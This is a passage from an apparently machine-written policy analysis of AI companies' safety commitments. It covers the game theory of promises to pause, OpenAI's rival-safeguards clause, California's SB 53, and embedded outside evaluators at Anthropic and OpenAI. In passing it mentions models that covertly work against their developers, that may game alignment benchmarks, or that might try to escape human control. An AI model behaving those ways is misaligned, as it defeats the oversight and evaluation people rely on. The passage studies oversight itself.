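| A close rival continues | 200 | 500 |
| A close rival also stops | 600 | 700 |

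When the company has no close rival, it prefers to stop, because it loses few customers by waiting and makes a costly accident less likely. If a close rival continues, stopping costs the company $300 million.

When the company makes the promise, it expects an 80% chance of having no close rival and a 20% chance of having one that continues. The promise also brings $150 million of immediate benefit in recruits and goodwill. If the company keeps the promise in both cases, it can expect 150 + 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 200 = $830 million. With no promise, it can expect 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 500 = $740 million. It therefore has good reason to make the promise and to intend to keep it. But if the rival does appear, the company has already received the $150 million, and it can then make $500 million by breaking the promise or $200 million by keeping it.

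Outsiders can do this arithmetic too, and if they expect the company to stop only when stopping suits it, they give it no credit for the promise. The company is then back at $740 million, so being unable to bind itself costs it $90 million. It would gain from a credible penalty on itself for breaking the promise, which it would then never have to pay.

A company might also break its promise because it has learned that its forecast was wrong. If p is the chance that there is a close rival that continues, a binding promise is worth 150 − 300p more than no promise, so it makes sense only when p is below 50%. A company might make the promise when it estimates p at 20%, then conclude that p was 70% all along. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its commitment to pause is partly of this kind. Outsiders can't easily tell a corrected forecast from a loss of resolve, because both tend to appear when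 the company has more to lose by keeping the promise.

A penalty deters a breach if its expected cost exceeds $300 million. If a regulator catches and punishes half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed $600 million.

Damage to its reputation can also deter a company from breaking a promise to stop, but only if people notice the breach and agree that it is one. Suppose continuing yields $500 million, stopping yields $200 million, and a recognized breach costs the company $400 million. Stopping is then the better choice only if the chance of recognition is above 75%. With a vague threshold, that chance might be 50%, and the company would continue. The company could also revise the promise first. If criticism of the revision costs only $100 million, revising and continuing yields $400 million, twice as much as stopping.

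A company is less tempted to break its promise to stop if its rival makes the same promise. Continuing gains the company $100 million if the rival stops, compared with $300 million if the rival continues. An expected penalty of $150 million would therefore be enough to make both companies keep the promise, but not enough to make one company stop while its rival continued. With no penalty, each would still be tempted to cheat, and if both did, each would get $500 million instead of the $600 million they would get if both stopped. Quick detection reduces this temptation, because a company that sees the other cheating can resume work before the cheater gains much.

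These payoffs leave out harm to everyone else. A government that counted that harm might want a company to stop even when the company would never choose to bind itself.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

A company can also write the hard case into its promise. In the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allows for another developer building or releasing a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that danger. It must also:

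- judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

The clause is more honest than an unconditional promise that the company would break in the same situation, since readers can see the exception from the start. It may also discourage rivals from cutting safeguards to get ahead, because they know OpenAI could follow, which makes the advantage less secure. If two companies adopt the clause, they can't use it to push each other's standards down, because each would have to keep its standards above the other's.

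But a single careless developer without such a clause can set the minimum for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and the careless rival's stop 40%. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until they stopped only 45%, they would still be "more protective" than the rival's, but the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 5% to 55%. Every other company with the same clause could make the same reduction. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition and gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase.

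The clause can also apply to a system that the rival has built but not released, which is the case where outsiders would find OpenAI's evidence hardest to check. The clause also doesn't mention the halt at the Critical level, which could end sooner if the standard for safeguards were lower.

Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because it puts OpenAI's reputation at risk if it uses the exception. OpenAI could strengthen the clause by having an outside body confirm the facts about the rival and by making any reduction expire after, say, six months unless that body confirms them again.

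### California's duty to follow a framework

SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

In the payoff example, one maximum fine would offset a third of one percent of the $300 million gained by continuing. The official finding that would come with the fine matters more, because it could settle whether the company broke its promise and so make reputational damage more certain.

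Whether the duty covers a promise also depends on which document contains it. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level and Anthropic's conditional promises to delay are in their voluntary documents, not in the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law. A company might therefore break one of these promises without breaching its duty to follow its legal framework. It can also amend that framework if it gives a reason.

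SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and it is too early to know how the attorney general will treat a company that breaks its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, says California has only begun to implement it and still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on government to verify what they claim. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The attorney general's investigation of the Hugging Face breach could be an early test.

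### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic explained that it can't make all its safety evidence public because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It said it would instead let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic started with METR, and six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent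 chez Anthropic* (2026) reports, but it can require redactions.

The published evidence did not become more complete after Anthropic lost its veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any of it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic likely redacted more this time because the second review drew on much more sensitive material, while the first used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list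 much of the important evidence it was unable to discuss.

Outside access has already proved useful in one case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report than in the public one that its research had not yet sped up by a factor of 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers learned of that doubt because METR had seen both versions.

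In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two evaluators, and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length.

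| Evaluator | Task | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can still disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, including faster AI research | Any non-public information | Main conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what staff said |
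| Transluce at OpenAI | A team spends six weeks checking OpenAI's alignment tests | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The restriction on internal-only models is serious because it would prevent Transluce from publishing results about a model like the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body that oversees the company would know about them.

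OpenAI's programme so far delivers less than Altman, its chief executive, pledged nine weeks earlier, and critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say it falls far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators have narrow access and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

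Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set for evaluators in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for details that would help an attacker but is harder to justify for a severity rating.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. These are fair points, and they mean that METR can't do the job of a bank regulator. But Gyges wrote before the evaluators had started work, and METR has since published a finding less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public account. In the payoff example, an evaluator of this kind makes a breach more likely to be noticed. It can't impose a penalty, although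 a company that sent its evaluators home just before an awkward result would be expected to explain why.

### A rule for changing the rules

Change logs can support a commitment with less effort than evaluators, but their usefulness depends on how detailed they are. In its 2025 log, OpenAI explains that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its operations. The entry on thresholds gives the general meaning of High and Critical but doesn't show the old wording next to the new, so someone who read only that entry wouldn't learn that helping an expert make a weak new biological threat no longer counted as High.

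A log of changes also omits updates that were expected but never made. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before an update was made.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. Two years would be too long in AI, where Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three. A delay could instead depend on the model under test:

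1. The company dates every definition and keeps the old versions public.
2. It announces a change before anyone knows the results that the change will affect. A looser definition applies only to models whose testing hasn't begun, while a stricter one can apply at once.
3. For two years after a change, it rates every event under both the old and the new definition.
4. Someone outside the company assigns the rating. The company may redact evidence but not the rating itself.

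Under this rule, Anthropic could still have excluded more insiders from its security standard in May 2025, but the change would not have applied to Claude Opus 4, which it released eight days later.

The double rating would keep a new definition from being mistaken for an improvement in safety. Suppose the bank in the earlier example counts every payment of $1,000 or more that its agent sends to the wrong account, and last year it counted 10. This year it decides to count only payments it can't recover within 30 days. It has 12 cases under the old definition and 3 under the new one. If it published only the new figure, it could report a fall from 10 to 3 in a year when errors rose by 20%. The new definition may still be the better measure of what customers lose.

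Outside raters need a precise claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and a definition of harm dated before deployment turns "this incident was minor" into such a claim. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The company would therefore need to say beforehand what each rating obliges it to do. Medicine's experience with trial registration suggests that somebody also has to check whether the company meets those obligations.

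### Objections to a fixed rule

Early definitions may be wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. A rule that delays every loosening of a threshold would keep a bad one in place for at least one more model. In the payoff example, that could cost a company $300 million for no gain in safety.

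This is a good argument for an emergency exception, which an outside body could grant when a model crosses a threshold but is plainly harmless. It applies much more to capability tests than to units of harm such as deaths. A company can keep the same units for years while revising its tests more often.

People can also game a fixed measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In AI, both the company and the model may game the measure. Cotra notes that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to game them. The simple rules that Kydland and Prescott favour are probably the easiest to game, since everyone knows exactly what counts.

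The best defence against gaming is to publish the definition but keep the test questions secret, and to have the evaluators replace them regularly. That won't help with incident counts, which a company can lower by deciding that an event doesn't qualify. To catch this, an outside rater would have to sample the events that the company left out.

The objection that strict rules discourage disclosure is the hardest to answer. Suppose that reporting a serious incident costs a company $50 million in bad publicity, while hiding it costs $200 million if somebody finds out. The company loses less on average by hiding the incident whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. A stricter rule that adds a $50 million penalty for the incident itself raises that threshold to 40%, because reporting then costs $100 million and discovery costs $250 million.

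A regulator could put most of the penalty on concealment instead. If discovery of a hidden incident cost a company $500 million and reporting it still cost $100 million, hiding it would save money on average only if the chance of discovery were below 20%. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI company could protect its staff in a similar way, but excusing the company itself would be harder to justify when other people had been hurt.

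Companies can also avoid a bad rating by not looking for problems, and a penalty for concealment doesn't apply to them because they have nothing to hide. The "cannot rule out" standard that Anthropic and OpenAI applied to Claude Opus 4 and Astra partly addresses this. Incident rules could work the same way, by giving an event the highest plausible rating until the company produces logs that justify a lower one.
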